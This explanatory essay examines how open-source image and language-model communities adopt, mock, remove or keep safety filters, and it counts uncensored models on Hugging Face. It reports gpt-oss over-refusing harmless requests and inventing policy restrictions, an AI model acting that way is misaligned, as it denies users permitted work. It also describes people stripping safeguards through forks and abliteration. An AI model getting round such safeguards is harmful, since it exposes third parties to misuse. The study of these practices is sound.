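Some developers then wanted the filter back. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, users struggled to get it working again, and someone from a start-up that generated many images asked whether it would take extra time. In *Safety Checker*, yekta asked the makers of a fine-tuned model to restore the filter so that the model would work with the usual Diffusers code, and reassured them that people could still deactivate it. Because the filter was included by default, other software had been written on the assumption that it would be there.

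*Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library*, a general policy Hugging Face published in March 2023, commits the maintainers to transparency, consistency, simplicity, accessibility, reproducibility and responsibility. Maintainers cannot determine from these principles whether a new model needs an output filter, and some of the principles can conflict. Simplicity favours leaving out an extra component, while responsibility might favour including it. The company defines responsibility as something it owes "to our users", although the introduction in the current documentation, *Diffusers’ Ethical Guidelines*, names deepfakes and non-consensual impersonation among the risks. Both versions list safety measures including restricted access to sensitive models and licences that forbid some uses, both of which leave the decision to whoever publishes the model.

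When users asked in *SDXL Safety Checker* whether the next major model, Stable Diffusion XL, had a filter, the reply said that Diffusers did not include one for that model and gave code for attaching the old one. That code returns each picture unaltered along with a yes-or-no answer, much as the request of October 2022 had proposed. A new program therefore has no filter unless its programmer knows about the code and adds it.

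### Defaults in other interfaces

Most people who make pictures at home use a graphical program rather than the library. AUTOMATIC1111's web interface, one of the most popular for Stable Diffusion, originally included the filter as an option that was off by default. Its developer, AUTOMATIC, then removed the filter in a change titled *remove NSFW filter and its dependency* and told users they could find it among the extensions if they still wanted it. The same change gave extensions a general way to process finished pictures, so the replacement could filter them as the original had.

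The title suggests that AUTOMATIC removed the filter for a practical reason, and AUTOMATIC gave no ethical one. The filter needed the Diffusers library, which the replacement, *stable diffusion webui nsfw censor*, installs only for people who choose it. Since the option had already been off, the removal probably changed little for most users. Volunteers later offered alternatives. One of them, *Stable Diffusion Web UI - NudeNet NSFW Censor* (w-e-w, 2023), is an extension that covers parts of a picture instead of blacking out the whole. It had 101 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. That suggests some demand, but not much for an interface with so many users.

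The installer for InvokeAI, another interface, asked users whether the filter should be on by default, according to InvokeAI's *NSFW Checker*, a page from November 2022. The filter blurred suspect pictures and added a warning icon. The developers preferred the name "NSFW Checker" to "safety checker" because the filter often missed violence and gore. They warned that it needed 1.2 gigabytes of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 that Stable Diffusion used, so it would not run on cards with less than 6 gigabytes. Users with cheap computers had to choose between using the filter and making larger pictures.

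The page justified the filter mainly by the user's interests. Users might not want to see sexual images, and distributing them might be illegal in some places. It also mentioned the licence's ban on exploiting vulnerable groups, but not the people whose faces might appear in the pictures. By July 2023, according to InvokeAI's *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, users could switch the filter on and off in the settings. They could also add an invisible watermark, which the team recommended for pictures they shared online. The watermark's stated purpose was to keep computer-made pictures out of the training data for future models, not to warn viewers about fakes.

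In 2024 the filter stopped working on new InvokeAI installations. In *feat: nsfw/watermark updates*, the maintainer psychedelicious first proposed that the program automatically check and watermark every picture as it saved it. This worked badly for editing, because a single edit could save six or more intermediate pictures, and if the filter blurred an early one, the program would pass the blurred version on to the next step. The maintainers dropped the idea and decided that users had to be able to control both features on screen. Another maintainer, lstein, thought the features had real uses "even if they aren't used all that frequently". The repair came out in May 2024, in the release that Softpedia's *What's new in InvokeAI 4.2.1* describes. The team spent time on a protection it believed few people used, which suggests that it was not hostile to filters.

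ComfyUI has no built-in content filter. Volunteers supply filters as add-ons, such as *ComfyUI Safety Checker*, which users can insert as a step in making a picture. The organisation behind ComfyUI also distances itself from restrictions inside the models it distributes. When a user complained about a model from the company Ideogram in *Censorship here is an unfunny joke*, a member of the organisation replied, "Censorship is NOT from ComfyUI side". The member explained that the model did have safety training, but that its failures came mostly from badly structured prompts. The member wanted to assign the blame correctly and get the picture working, and took no position on whether the safety training was a good idea.

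### Face-swapping tools and their forks

Face-swapping programs are a harder case because nearly every picture they make shows a real person. The program roop, which appeared in May 2023, needed only one photograph of a face and no training, so it required much less of the user than the project Widder and colleagues studied. Its author, s0md3v, included a check that stopped it from working on nudity, and told users to get consent and label their deepfakes.

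Forks without the check appeared, as the earlier project's leaders had predicted. The *roop unleashed* developers advertise "Uncensored Deepfakes for images and videos". According to *roop-cam Discussions*, another developer based a live video program on an unfiltered fork called nsfw-roop.

The forks did not clearly win over roop's users. s0md3v's *roop* collected about 30,500 stars, whereas C0untFloyd's *roop-unleashed* had 2,416 in December 2024. Stars are a poor measure of use, because people rarely remove them when they change programs, and roop also had more time to collect them because it came first. The fork also offered a browser interface, batch processing and live video, so some of its users may have come for those features rather than the missing filter.

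C0untFloyd's fork outlasted the original as a maintained project. It was still receiving new features in April 2024, by which time s0md3v had given up roop. s0md3v left because of a video in the documentation, not because users had left over the filter. s0md3v explains in *Roop* that a developer with permission to change the code added the "problematic video" while s0md3v was taking a break in the summer of 2023, and nobody raised it for two weeks. s0md3v called this "a complete breach of trust" and no longer wanted to oversee software "with such ethical issues".

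The leader who feared a fork had also expected it to have no ethical guidelines. The fork's developers dropped the part of the guidelines that the program could enforce, but kept a disclaimer much like the original's. In it, they suggest that users get consent and label their deepfakes, and they disclaim responsibility for what users do.

The developers of FaceFusion, a similar program, kept its filter. In a copy of the program's *FAQ*, they answer a question about why it halts after analysing a file: "We don't allow NSFW content due to ethical considerations." Some users evidently mistook the filter for a malfunction. The developers also explain that InsightFace, which supplied the face-swapping model, had declined to release higher-resolution versions on ethical grounds. Users cannot get around that decision by editing FaceFusion's code, because those versions were never public.

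FaceFusion's filter is easier to remove. On a copy of the program hosted on Hugging Face, a user called dangitdarnit proposed a change described as "Allows nsfw". Someone asked how it did so, and the owner of the copy accepted it with almost no discussion. As participants in Widder's interviews expected, people did remove a filter and share the result. The record does not show the damage they expected to the original project, and it cannot show how many people stopped at FaceFusion's filter and never looked for another copy.

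### Filters for other people's pictures

Maintainers are more likely to keep filters in software that serves strangers. In May 2024, *feat(text-to-image): integrate NSFW safety checker* (rickstaa, 2024) added the old Stable Diffusion filter to a program that generates images on a server at the request of other software. The filter was optional at first, and then the project turned it on by default. The server still returns every image, with a label showing whether the filter flagged it as explicit, so the application can show, blur or discard it. A false alarm does much less harm this way because the image is not lost.

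Replicate, a company that runs models for its customers, describes a stricter policy in *Safety checking*. It keeps a filter on for people who use Stable Diffusion XL, Flux or their fine-tuned versions through its website. The company says this is "to protect users", but admits that the filter can be too restrictive. Volunteers who host public demonstrations may also keep the filter on. When Rob2, in *Error - Safety Checker*, complained that one demonstration often produced only black images, the reply was that Rob2 could make a private copy and run it without the filter, which would leave the public version unchanged.

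| Software | Filter in the standard version | What happens to a suspect picture |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusers with Stable Diffusion 1 | On; optional from October 2022 | Black square |
| Diffusers with Stable Diffusion XL | None | Nothing, unless the programmer adds a filter |
| AUTOMATIC1111 | Off by default, later a separate extension | Black square, if the user installs the extension |
| InvokeAI | The user chooses | Blur and a warning icon |
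| ComfyUI | None; volunteers offer add-ons | Depends on the add-on |
| roop and FaceFusion | On | The program refuses to process it |
| rickstaa's server software | On | The picture comes back with a label |

Maintainers of general image programs dropped the filter or left it to the user, while operators of public services kept it, even though both groups knew it made mistakes. This may be because someone who runs a server may be held responsible for what strangers make on it and can't assume that every visitor wants to see nudity, while someone running a program at home has neither problem. The face-swapping tools are the exception, since they run on home computers but s0md3v and FaceFusion's developers both gave ethical reasons for restricting them. Abuse was a much more obvious use of those programs, so their developers may have found it harder to treat a filter as a matter of personal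 preference.

### What people put in an issue tracker

Ethical reasons are rare in the other projects' records, but issue trackers are meant for reporting faults. Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026) studied the tracker of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, in *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*. They collected 43,806 issues from January 2021 to June 2026 that mentioned terms such as "Copilot" or "LLM", then used a classifier to pick out the 25,227 that seemed to be about AI. In a sample of 169 that they checked by hand, 49 percent concerned bugs and 21 percent productivity. Hallucination, false output that a model presents as fact, accounted for 2.4 percent, and licensing for 0.6 percent.

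Rumriankit and colleagues note that surveys of developers often emphasise concerns about false output and licences, and conclude that issue trackers mainly capture the daily work of running the software. If these concerns barely appear in trackers, the absence of a debate about consent in an image program's tracker proves very little about what its maintainers think. The comparison is loose, since a code editor raises different ethical questions from a deepfake program, and the study did not count ethics as a separate theme. It did find some discussion of content filters, including messages that asked users to rephrase a prompt.

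Issue trackers are much better evidence of what people did than of what they thought. The AUTOMATIC1111 record shows exactly which filter was removed and what replaced it, regardless of what its developer thought about nudity. But users whose filter works have no reason to open an issue, and neither do those who simply switch it off, so the complaints cannot show how many users kept the default. Some decisions are also made outside the trackers. Hugging Face and Stability AI chose the black squares in private discussions, which came up on GitHub only because a user asked for a different design.

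## Why do users mock and reject safety built into a model?

Users could delete Stable Diffusion's output filter, but data filtering and refusal training shape the model's weights. A user who objects has to retrain the model, find a version someone else has retrained, or put up with it. The effects of these methods are also harder to identify. A black square plainly comes from a filter, but a badly drawn hand could have many causes, and users have sometimes blamed safety measures without good evidence.

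### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the first version. The company had removed most sexual images from the training data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes founder Emad Mostaque's explanation on Discord: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model."

The argument depends on image models' ability to combine subjects they learned separately, as when they draw an astronaut on a horse. A model that has learned what children look like and what sex looks like can put the two together, even if its training data contained no such picture. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* pointed out that Midjourney, a closed competitor, could check prompts and so felt free to train on sexual images. Stability AI, by contrast,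 had to act before it published the weights.

Many users were unimpressed. One Reddit user quoted by Creative Bloq wrote, "They have nerfed the model," using gamers' slang for making a weapon or character weaker. Another thought that the choice "should be in the hands of the end user". Someone on Twitter accused Stability AI of "forcing puritan values onto everyone". Unstable Diffusion, a community that made sexual images, planned to raise money for models without restrictions, and one of its moderators argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. The face-swapping developers had compared their software to paint to disclaim responsibility for what users did with it, and the moderator used nearly the same comparison to claim a right to an unrestricted tool.

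Mostaque replied that users could add sexual content back by fine-tuning, and that no critic had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that included both children and sexual content. Critics who called the removal puritanical missed his stated reason, which was concern about child abuse, not disapproval of nudity. But the removal also restricted people who wanted to make legal pictures of adults, and they could fairly object.

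His first reply also exposes a weakness in the safeguard. If someone retrains the model on sexual content while it can still generate images of children, the combination he was worried about returns. The filtering therefore mostly stops people who won't fine-tune a model or look for one that someone else has fine-tuned. One user, presumably trying to be reassuring, told the others not to panic because "you'll be able to generate your favorite celeb naked soon", although the celebrities would have had good reason to prefer the filtered version.

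Users' main grievance may have been the loss of artists' names rather than of sexual content, as The Algorithmic Bridge concluded from the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit. Users had been adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to their prompts to get dramatic fantasy scenes, and Rutkowski, a living artist, had publicly objected to such copying. The phrase stopped working in version 2.0, and users called the new model "a step back," which was among the milder reactions.

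Sources disagree about why artists' names stopped working in prompts. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Stability AI deleted famous artists' names from the picture labels. Mostaque denied removing artists and blamed a change of text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. The first version used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data included many artists and celebrities. Its replacement, OpenCLIP, was trained on a public dataset with far fewer of them. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, also distinguishes the filtering of sexual images from the change of encoder, but thought it reasonable to assume that fear of lawsuits had influenced the encoder change.

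If Mostaque was right, much of what users called nerfing had nothing to do with the safety filtering. Someone who typed a favourite prompt and got a worse picture could not easily tell which change was responsible. Another reader of The Algorithmic Bridge judged the two changes differently, disliking the removal of sexual images as a restriction on freedom but welcoming the removal of artists' names because it might reduce hostility to the technology.

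### Stable Diffusion 3

The next big dispute began on 12 June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3. According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, users filled the Reddit forum with pictures of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies, along with memes about how bad the model was. Some asked whether the release was "supposed to be a joke".

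Many users blamed data filtering, reasoning that a model that has seen few naked bodies won't learn how bodies fit together and so will draw clothed people badly too. Civitai's chief executive agreed, and wrote that the filtering provided "safety for Stability AI" rather than for users. He had made a similar claim about the earlier Stable Diffusion XL, writing that the failure to capture penises in the training data "means that fingers look funny now".

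Stability AI did use detectors to remove explicit images before training, as its March 2024 research paper describes. Some users also generated less deformed bodies by putting sexual terms in the negative prompt, a list of things the picture should not contain. This is weak evidence that missing photographs caused the deformities, because it shows only that those words affect the picture. 404 Media's reporter could not establish whether the users were right, and Stability AI did not respond to questions.

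It is plausible that removing explicit images from the training data caused the deformed bodies, because a model can't learn much about something absent from its data, but the launch didn't prove it. Users were comparing the new model with earlier ones that differed in many respects, and long community fine-tuning had largely fixed deformed bodies in some of those. A proper test would compare two models trained in the same way, one with the explicit images and one without, on ordinary pictures of clothed people. 404 Media describes no such comparison. Stability AI had good reasons to filter in any case. In December 2023, 404 Media had reported that LAION-5B, the dataset behind earlier versions, contained over a thousand verified instances of child sexual abuse material.

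The dispute over the licence had the greatest practical consequences. On 17 June, Civitai temporarily banned Stable Diffusion 3 and every model trained on its pictures. Civitai feared that the licence gave Stability AI power over these models, and that a future owner of the troubled firm might demand fees or have them taken down. The head of Invoke, which makes the InvokeAI interface, objected that people who fine-tuned the model would not own the result. The two companies then joined the creator of ComfyUI to launch the Open Model Initiative, which aimed to develop models with permissive licences.

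Civitai's stated reason for the ban was ownership, although its chief executive had also complained about safety. That reason would have applied however well the model drew hands. The Open Model Initiative also promised to deal with substantiated complaints from artists and other people whose names or likenesses models had used without consent.

### Chatbots that refuse harmless requests

Soon after Meta released the language model Llama 2 in July 2023, users began mocking its chat version by sharing harmless questions that it would not answer. A standard example was how to "kill" a process, which is what programmers call stopping a program. The model had responded to the violent word rather than to the meaning of the question.

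Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers usually measure it by writing harmless questions that contain alarming words and calculating the share that a model declines. This rate is normally higher than in everyday use because they choose difficult questions. They also need to test harmful requests, since a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

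Even counting refusals takes some judgement. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) studies how chatbots answer questions about political figures, and it measures refusals in general rather than over-refusal. It separates errors, canned messages and refusals that the model generates itself. All the models produced some refusals of this last kind, and YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral did so significantly more often than the others. But some of these refusals only stated that the model had no information about the person. Such an answer is better than an invented biography, yet a simple count would make a model that gives it look more censored than one that invents details.

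The difference between the three types also matters to people who run models at home. Errors and canned messages suggest a guardrail around the model, which a company may keep on its own servers. But when a model writes its own refusals, that behavior can be part of the weights people download.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls safety "foundational" to the company's approach to open models. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Mowshowitz judged the models clearly good at the kinds of reasoning they were built for, but found the safety mechanisms "obtrusive enough that many are complaining". He added that many people had reportedly set the models up incorrectly, so first impressions might be unreliable.

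Reasoning models generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, and gpt-oss users could read it. The day after the release, busssard (2025), in *OpenAI OSS Model Policy Contains Directions on Rokos Basilisk*, described asking for a limerick about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who did not help to create it. The model's reasoning included a statement that it had to obey the policy and a check on whether the subject was "disallowed content". An over-refusal test would count this as a success if the model went on to write the limerick, but the user would still have seen it check whether a comic poem was allowed and, on a home computer, have had to wait for the check to finish.

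A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's review reported that gpt-oss tended to over-refuse and sometimes cited implausible policy restrictions that it had made up. At other times it cited a rule that might well exist but applied it in a confused way. This is worse than excessive caution because users can't work out what the real limits are.

In *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens*, Theodophilus reported a similar problem as a bug. OpenAI advertised that the larger model could write up to 131,072 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When Theodophilus ran it on a private cluster, it cited vague length limits and refused requests because they would use too many resources. A rule against heavy resource use makes sense on OpenAI's shared servers, but not on a user's own machine. Theodophilus assumed that OpenAI had left old policies in the model, but the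 LessWrong comment suggests that the model might have invented them.

Theodophilus did not object to safety itself, but warned that limits like these would encourage people to "abliterate" the model, the community's word for altering the weights so that it no longer refuses. A user who only wants longer answers may then download a version that also no longer refuses dangerous requests. Over-refusal can therefore leave third parties less protected.

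These comments show that gpt-oss refused some harmless requests or raised needless concerns about them, but there are too few of them to tell whether this happened once in ten requests or once in a thousand.

### How often users complain about refusals

Two studies better show how much users talk about the subject. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models themselves. The data run from March 2023 to January 2025, which includes the months after Llama 2's release but ends before gpt-oss's. Software sorted the posts by topic, and one researcher then labelled the themes in 55 much-discussed threads about openness and the reasons for adopting open models.

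The researcher labeled 34 passages as being about censorship, compared with 314 about open source, 284 about tinkering, 144 about cost and 129 about privacy. Of the censorship passages, 26 argued that models shouldn't be censored, and 8 argued that uncensored models give a truer picture of people. The choice of threads probably affected these numbers, since discussions about openness mention open source a lot. Still, people who gave reasons for running their own models talked much more about privacy and cost than about refusals.

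The members who did object called the filters on proprietary models "paternalistic" and compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Some wanted to write horror stories or erotic role-play. One argued that blocking sexual output made a model reason worse, much as the Stable Diffusion users had blamed filtering for bad anatomy. Members generally saw little risk in misuse, because they expected bad actors to exist with or without open models.

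Their main target was the proprietary services, and open-weight models were supposed to be the alternative. That may help explain the irritation with gpt-oss. A person who bought an expensive graphics card to escape a company's rules will be especially annoyed to find what look like the same rules in the downloaded model.

In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the discussion pages attached to models on Hugging Face. They labelled 662 threads about 38 models, including both gpt-oss models and several later versions of Llama, but not Llama 2. Only two threads concerned content moderation, and another two concerned bias. Users asked for permission to download a model in 85 threads and discussed output quality in 53.

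Many requests for permission concerned Llama models, which Meta releases only to people who apply and accept its licence. One applicant complained of being rejected "for no reason" after giving little more than a name and an affiliation. In Liu and colleagues' sample, this kind of anger about access and licensing was far more common than anger about refusals.

The figure of two threads in 662 probably understates the interest in refusals, because Liu and colleagues left out models whose pages consisted mainly of non-technical or political debate. One was r1-1776, which Perplexity made by retraining a Chinese model to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Model pages, like issue trackers, also attract mostly requests for practical help, while jokes are more likely to appear on Reddit. Even so, someone who read only the memes would greatly overestimate how much time users spend fighting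 safety training.

### Reporting a fault or rejecting the aim

Users may mock a safeguard to report a defect, to reject its purpose or to show that they belong to the group. One way to tell the first two apart is to ask whether a model that made no mistakes would satisfy the person complaining. Theodophilus would probably have been content with a model that wrote long answers when asked. People who posted deformed bodies from Stable Diffusion 3 would probably have been content with one that drew bodies correctly, since their images, such as a woman with her torso on backwards, showed the model's mistakes.

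A perfect detector of sexual images would not have satisfied the user who complained of "puritan values", because it would have made Stable Diffusion 2.0 more restrictive in exactly the way this person disliked. But in the same post, the user also complained that the detector reacted to "every other classical painting", which suggests false alarms like those from the separate output filter. Fixing the detector would have addressed this second complaint. Many posts probably mix objections to a restriction with complaints about its errors, because errors give people who already oppose the restriction an easy argument against it.

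The evidence that jokes mark membership is weaker, because neither study asked people why they joked. Words such as "nerfed" and "abliterate" do mark someone as a regular, and Civitai's chief executive clearly distinguished "us" from Stability AI. The Reddit discussion of version 2.0 was also very one-sided. The Algorithmic Bridge reported only one comment that captured its writer's view, from someone who asked how it would feel to lose work to a machine that copied one's style. Others who agreed may have kept quiet, or there may have been none. Many people presumably laughed at the mangled hands without having an opinion on data filtering.

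### A safeguard with a published cost

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight language model, and reported that it had used data filtering to remove material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. It picked up the ability from security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

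It then compared the model with and without the cuts, a comparison missing from the argument over Stable Diffusion 3. Each version received the source code of a real program with a known flaw, a short hint and a working copy, and had to make the program run code the model chose. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

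The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the gain, 9.5 points out of about 57. Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. It did not want an open-weight model to extend the limit of what any AI can do in hacking, and it argued that open models help defenders check old code that nobody else has time to review. By its own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7 percent. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that model without the cuts, but scored slightly below it with them. The cuts therefore kept K3.1 Pro from setting a new high among these open-weight models, but an attacker could still download the slightly better DeepSeek model.

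Early complaints about the model had little to do with the missing data. On the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert described the replies to a question about people's impressions as "a mixed bag", since some users found the model disappointing and others found it fine. His co-host, Florian Brand, brought up an allegation that Moonshot had paid people to promote the model without disclosing it. Lambert knew of one screenshot that supported the allegation but of nobody who had corroborated it. Franzen (2026) also featured the allegation prominently in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

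These reactions date from the first few days, before Moonshot had published the weights it had promised by 4 November, so they aren't evidence that users accepted the filtering. But there is good reason to expect less anger than in 2022. Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 could no longer make things they had been making the week before. K3.1 Pro was much better at security work than the model it replaced, and Franzen reports that the score on one independent test rose from 58 to 95 percent. Flaws in images, such as a hand with seven fingers, are also easy to see, while most people will never notice that a model has become slightly worse at writing exploits.

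Security professionals are the most likely to object, and they have a better case than casual users. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* describes an attack that users of one closed model launched by accident, and argues that guardrails then kept other closed models from helping the defenders. Such over-refusals can do real damage. Data filtering avoids the refusal but can leave the model without a skill that defenders need, and they can't restore it by explaining that their purpose is legitimate.

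Moonshot's comparison also does not answer the usual complaint about nerfing. Moonshot measured the skill it wanted to reduce, whereas users of Stable Diffusion 3 believed that filtering had damaged something else. Settling that question for K3.1 Pro would require running the same tests of ordinary programming on both versions. Outsiders can test the released version, but they would need Moonshot's help to test the other, which the company has good reason not to publish.

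## How common are models with the safety training removed, and who makes them?

Users who are tired of refusals can download an "uncensored" model, in which someone has deliberately weakened or removed the refusal training. Published counts of these models on Hugging Face range from about 3,500 to more than 11,000, mainly because researchers disagree about what to count.

### Three counts

The three main studies count repositories, the pages where Hugging Face users store a model's files. Several repositories can hold versions of the same model.

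In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched names, tags and model cards for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "unlock". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories of text-generating models, from 1,303 accounts. The search terms were broad and included "roleplay", so the count could include models fine-tuned for roleplay that still refused everything the original model refused.

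Keyword searches also miss models with poor descriptions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, therefore built a network of 17,104 language models and 1,309 datasets, linking each to the models and data it came from. They trained a classifier on 2,436 models they had already labelled. The classifier relies partly on these links, so it can identify a model with an uninformative description as uncensored if its maker trained it on data known to be harmful. It identified 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025. It was right on 98.9 percent of the labelled models, compared with 74 percent for keyword matching. These were fairly easy cases, though, because half were advertised as uncensored and the other half came from organisations that described their safety training.

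Lin and colleagues counted any model without safeguards, whether or not someone had removed them. The most downloaded model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, never had any. The list also includes r1-1776, Perplexity's retrained version of a Chinese model.

The AI security firm 10a Labs used a narrower definition. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), it searched with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 prolific accounts. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30 percent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges, which combine the weights of several models. All dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

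| Study | What it counts | Total | Repackaged copies | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Text models that match a search term | 8,608 | At least 4,609 in a format for home computers | About 4,000 |
| Lin and colleagues | Language models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 | 8,647 | 2,951 |
| 10a Labs | Models whose safeguards someone removed | 12,182 | 8,164 | 4,018 |

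The totals are much closer to each other without the copies. There were probably between three and four thousand distinct uncensored models, although each study includes some that the others would leave out.

Simpler searches give different numbers. Casper (2025) reported about 7,000 results for the words "uncensored" and "abliterated" in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported more than 6,500 models with one of three such tags in July 2026, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The two searches were different, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline.

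Uncensored models are a small part of what Hugging Face hosts. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes a crawl that found 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, and 10a Labs' total was less than half of one percent of that number. The share among language models must be higher, since the crawl also included models for images, speech and other purposes.

### How uncensored are they?

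Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, such as writing a script to defraud elderly people. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 percent of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. One unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39 percent, so the other four averaged about 14 percent. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300 it almost always agreed with Sokhansanj about whether a model had complied.

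The difference is too large to be an accident of grading, but the 80 percent figure needs qualifying. Sokhansanj chose large, recent models that appeared to be modified, so the test can't show how many of the 8,608 repositories really hold uncensored models. The definition of "unsafe" was also broad. More than a dozen requests tested compliance with Chinese regulations, and one asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which many people would want a chatbot to write.

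Lin and colleagues provide better evidence that the modifications cause the difference, because they compared modified models with their originals. Retrained models answered 78 percent of harmful requests, compared with 21 percent for their originals. Abliterated models answered 68 percent, compared with 13 percent for theirs. The uncensored models as a group still refused about three requests in ten. They answered 89 percent of the requests about malware but only 40 percent of those about adult content.

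### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs divides the people who publish these models into producers, who remove the safeguards, and redistributors, who repackage the result. It found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 percent of the producers also redistributed. It saw no sign that the two groups coordinated; redistributors could take what producers had already made public.

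In 10a Labs' data, 61 percent of producers had published only one uncensored model, while 22 accounts had made 31 percent of the originals. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the copies. The largest, mradermacher, had published 2,905 copies, or 36 percent. It describes itself as a team, uses a partly automated process and takes requests from the public. Sokhansanj found a similar concentration in downloads, with models from five accounts receiving 60.6 percent of the downloads that Hugging Face reported.

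A redistributor may have no opinion about safety training. The third-largest account had published more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were uncensored copies, so it was probably converting nearly every model it found. Triangle104, the second-largest, seems to have cared more about the content, because it chose models labeled as uncensored in their names or descriptions.

### More models after an automated tool

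Removing safeguards used to take some knowledge of how language models work, but in November 2025 a programmer released a tool that automates the process. Producers published about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

The tool probably caused much of this increase, but perhaps not all of it. 10a Labs attributes a little over half of the new originals to the tool, which leaves about 150 a month not attributed to it, well above the earlier total of 89. Either other methods became more popular too, or some people used the tool without mentioning it. The second explanation is plausible, because 21 percent of all the originals have no information about how their makers produced them.

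The tool also made it easy for one person to publish many models. People who used it averaged 4.6 models each. One account used it on models from 72 different families in 79 days. A fourfold rise in uploads therefore doesn't mean that four times as many people object to safety training.

### What happens when an original disappears

Deleting a model has a limited effect when other people have copied it. 10a Labs' figures work out at an average of 2.4 copies for each original, so deleting the original leaves about 70 percent of the repositories where people could download the model (2.4 of 3.4).

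The number of copies per original varied widely. huihui-ai had published 192 originals, and other people had made about 1,800 copies of them, or more than nine each. Deleting one of those originals would still leave about 90 percent of the repositories for that model. Originals from other producers averaged about 1.9 copies each. Some presumably had none, and deleting one of those would remove it from public view unless somebody had kept the files.

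Compressed copies use less memory and work nearly as well as the originals for most purposes. Lin and colleagues found that compressed models answered 68 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72 percent for the models they came from, so compression did not restore the refusals.

Copies may be less popular than their number suggests, since Sokhansanj reports that compressed models made up 47.5 percent of repositories but only 10.1 percent of downloads. If that is right, losing an original matters more than the 70 percent figure implies. But Sokhansanj also attributes 21.5 percent of all downloads to mradermacher, which mainly supplies compressed copies. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and Sokhansanj warns that the compression data came from labels rather than the files themselves.

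Lin and colleagues also found copies of 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33 percent, on at least one of five other platforms. Taking a model down from Hugging Face doesn't remove these copies.

Removing a large redistributor takes down far more repositories than removing a typical producer. After 10a Labs collected its data, Triangle104's profile and models, including 936 uncensored copies, disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says other copies of these models remain elsewhere, but it gives no count. As long as the originals remain, anyone with a suitable computer can compress them again. Losing a large redistributor would probably inconvenience users until someone else took over the work.

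### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model, and found 1,643. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 percent each. 10a Labs classified 411 of the applications (25 percent) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

The first label covers programs designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and programs for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". A program for writing legal erotic stories could count as malicious under that last phrase. Security testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, also routinely use hacking tools. Some of the 411 programs clearly deserve the label, such as one that advertises itself as a malware generator. But the 25 percent figure also includes programs that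 many people would consider harmless.

The second label is no better, because 10a Labs had no category for benign applications. The best label that a program for summarising a user's own documents could get was "ambiguous". 10a Labs justifies this by calling the removal of safeguards "a deliberate design choice". Whoever modified the model did make that choice, but the application's developer may only have wanted something convenient. 10a Labs found that Dolphin, the most common family of uncensored models, was popular mainly because it was easy to install through Ollama, a program for running models at home.

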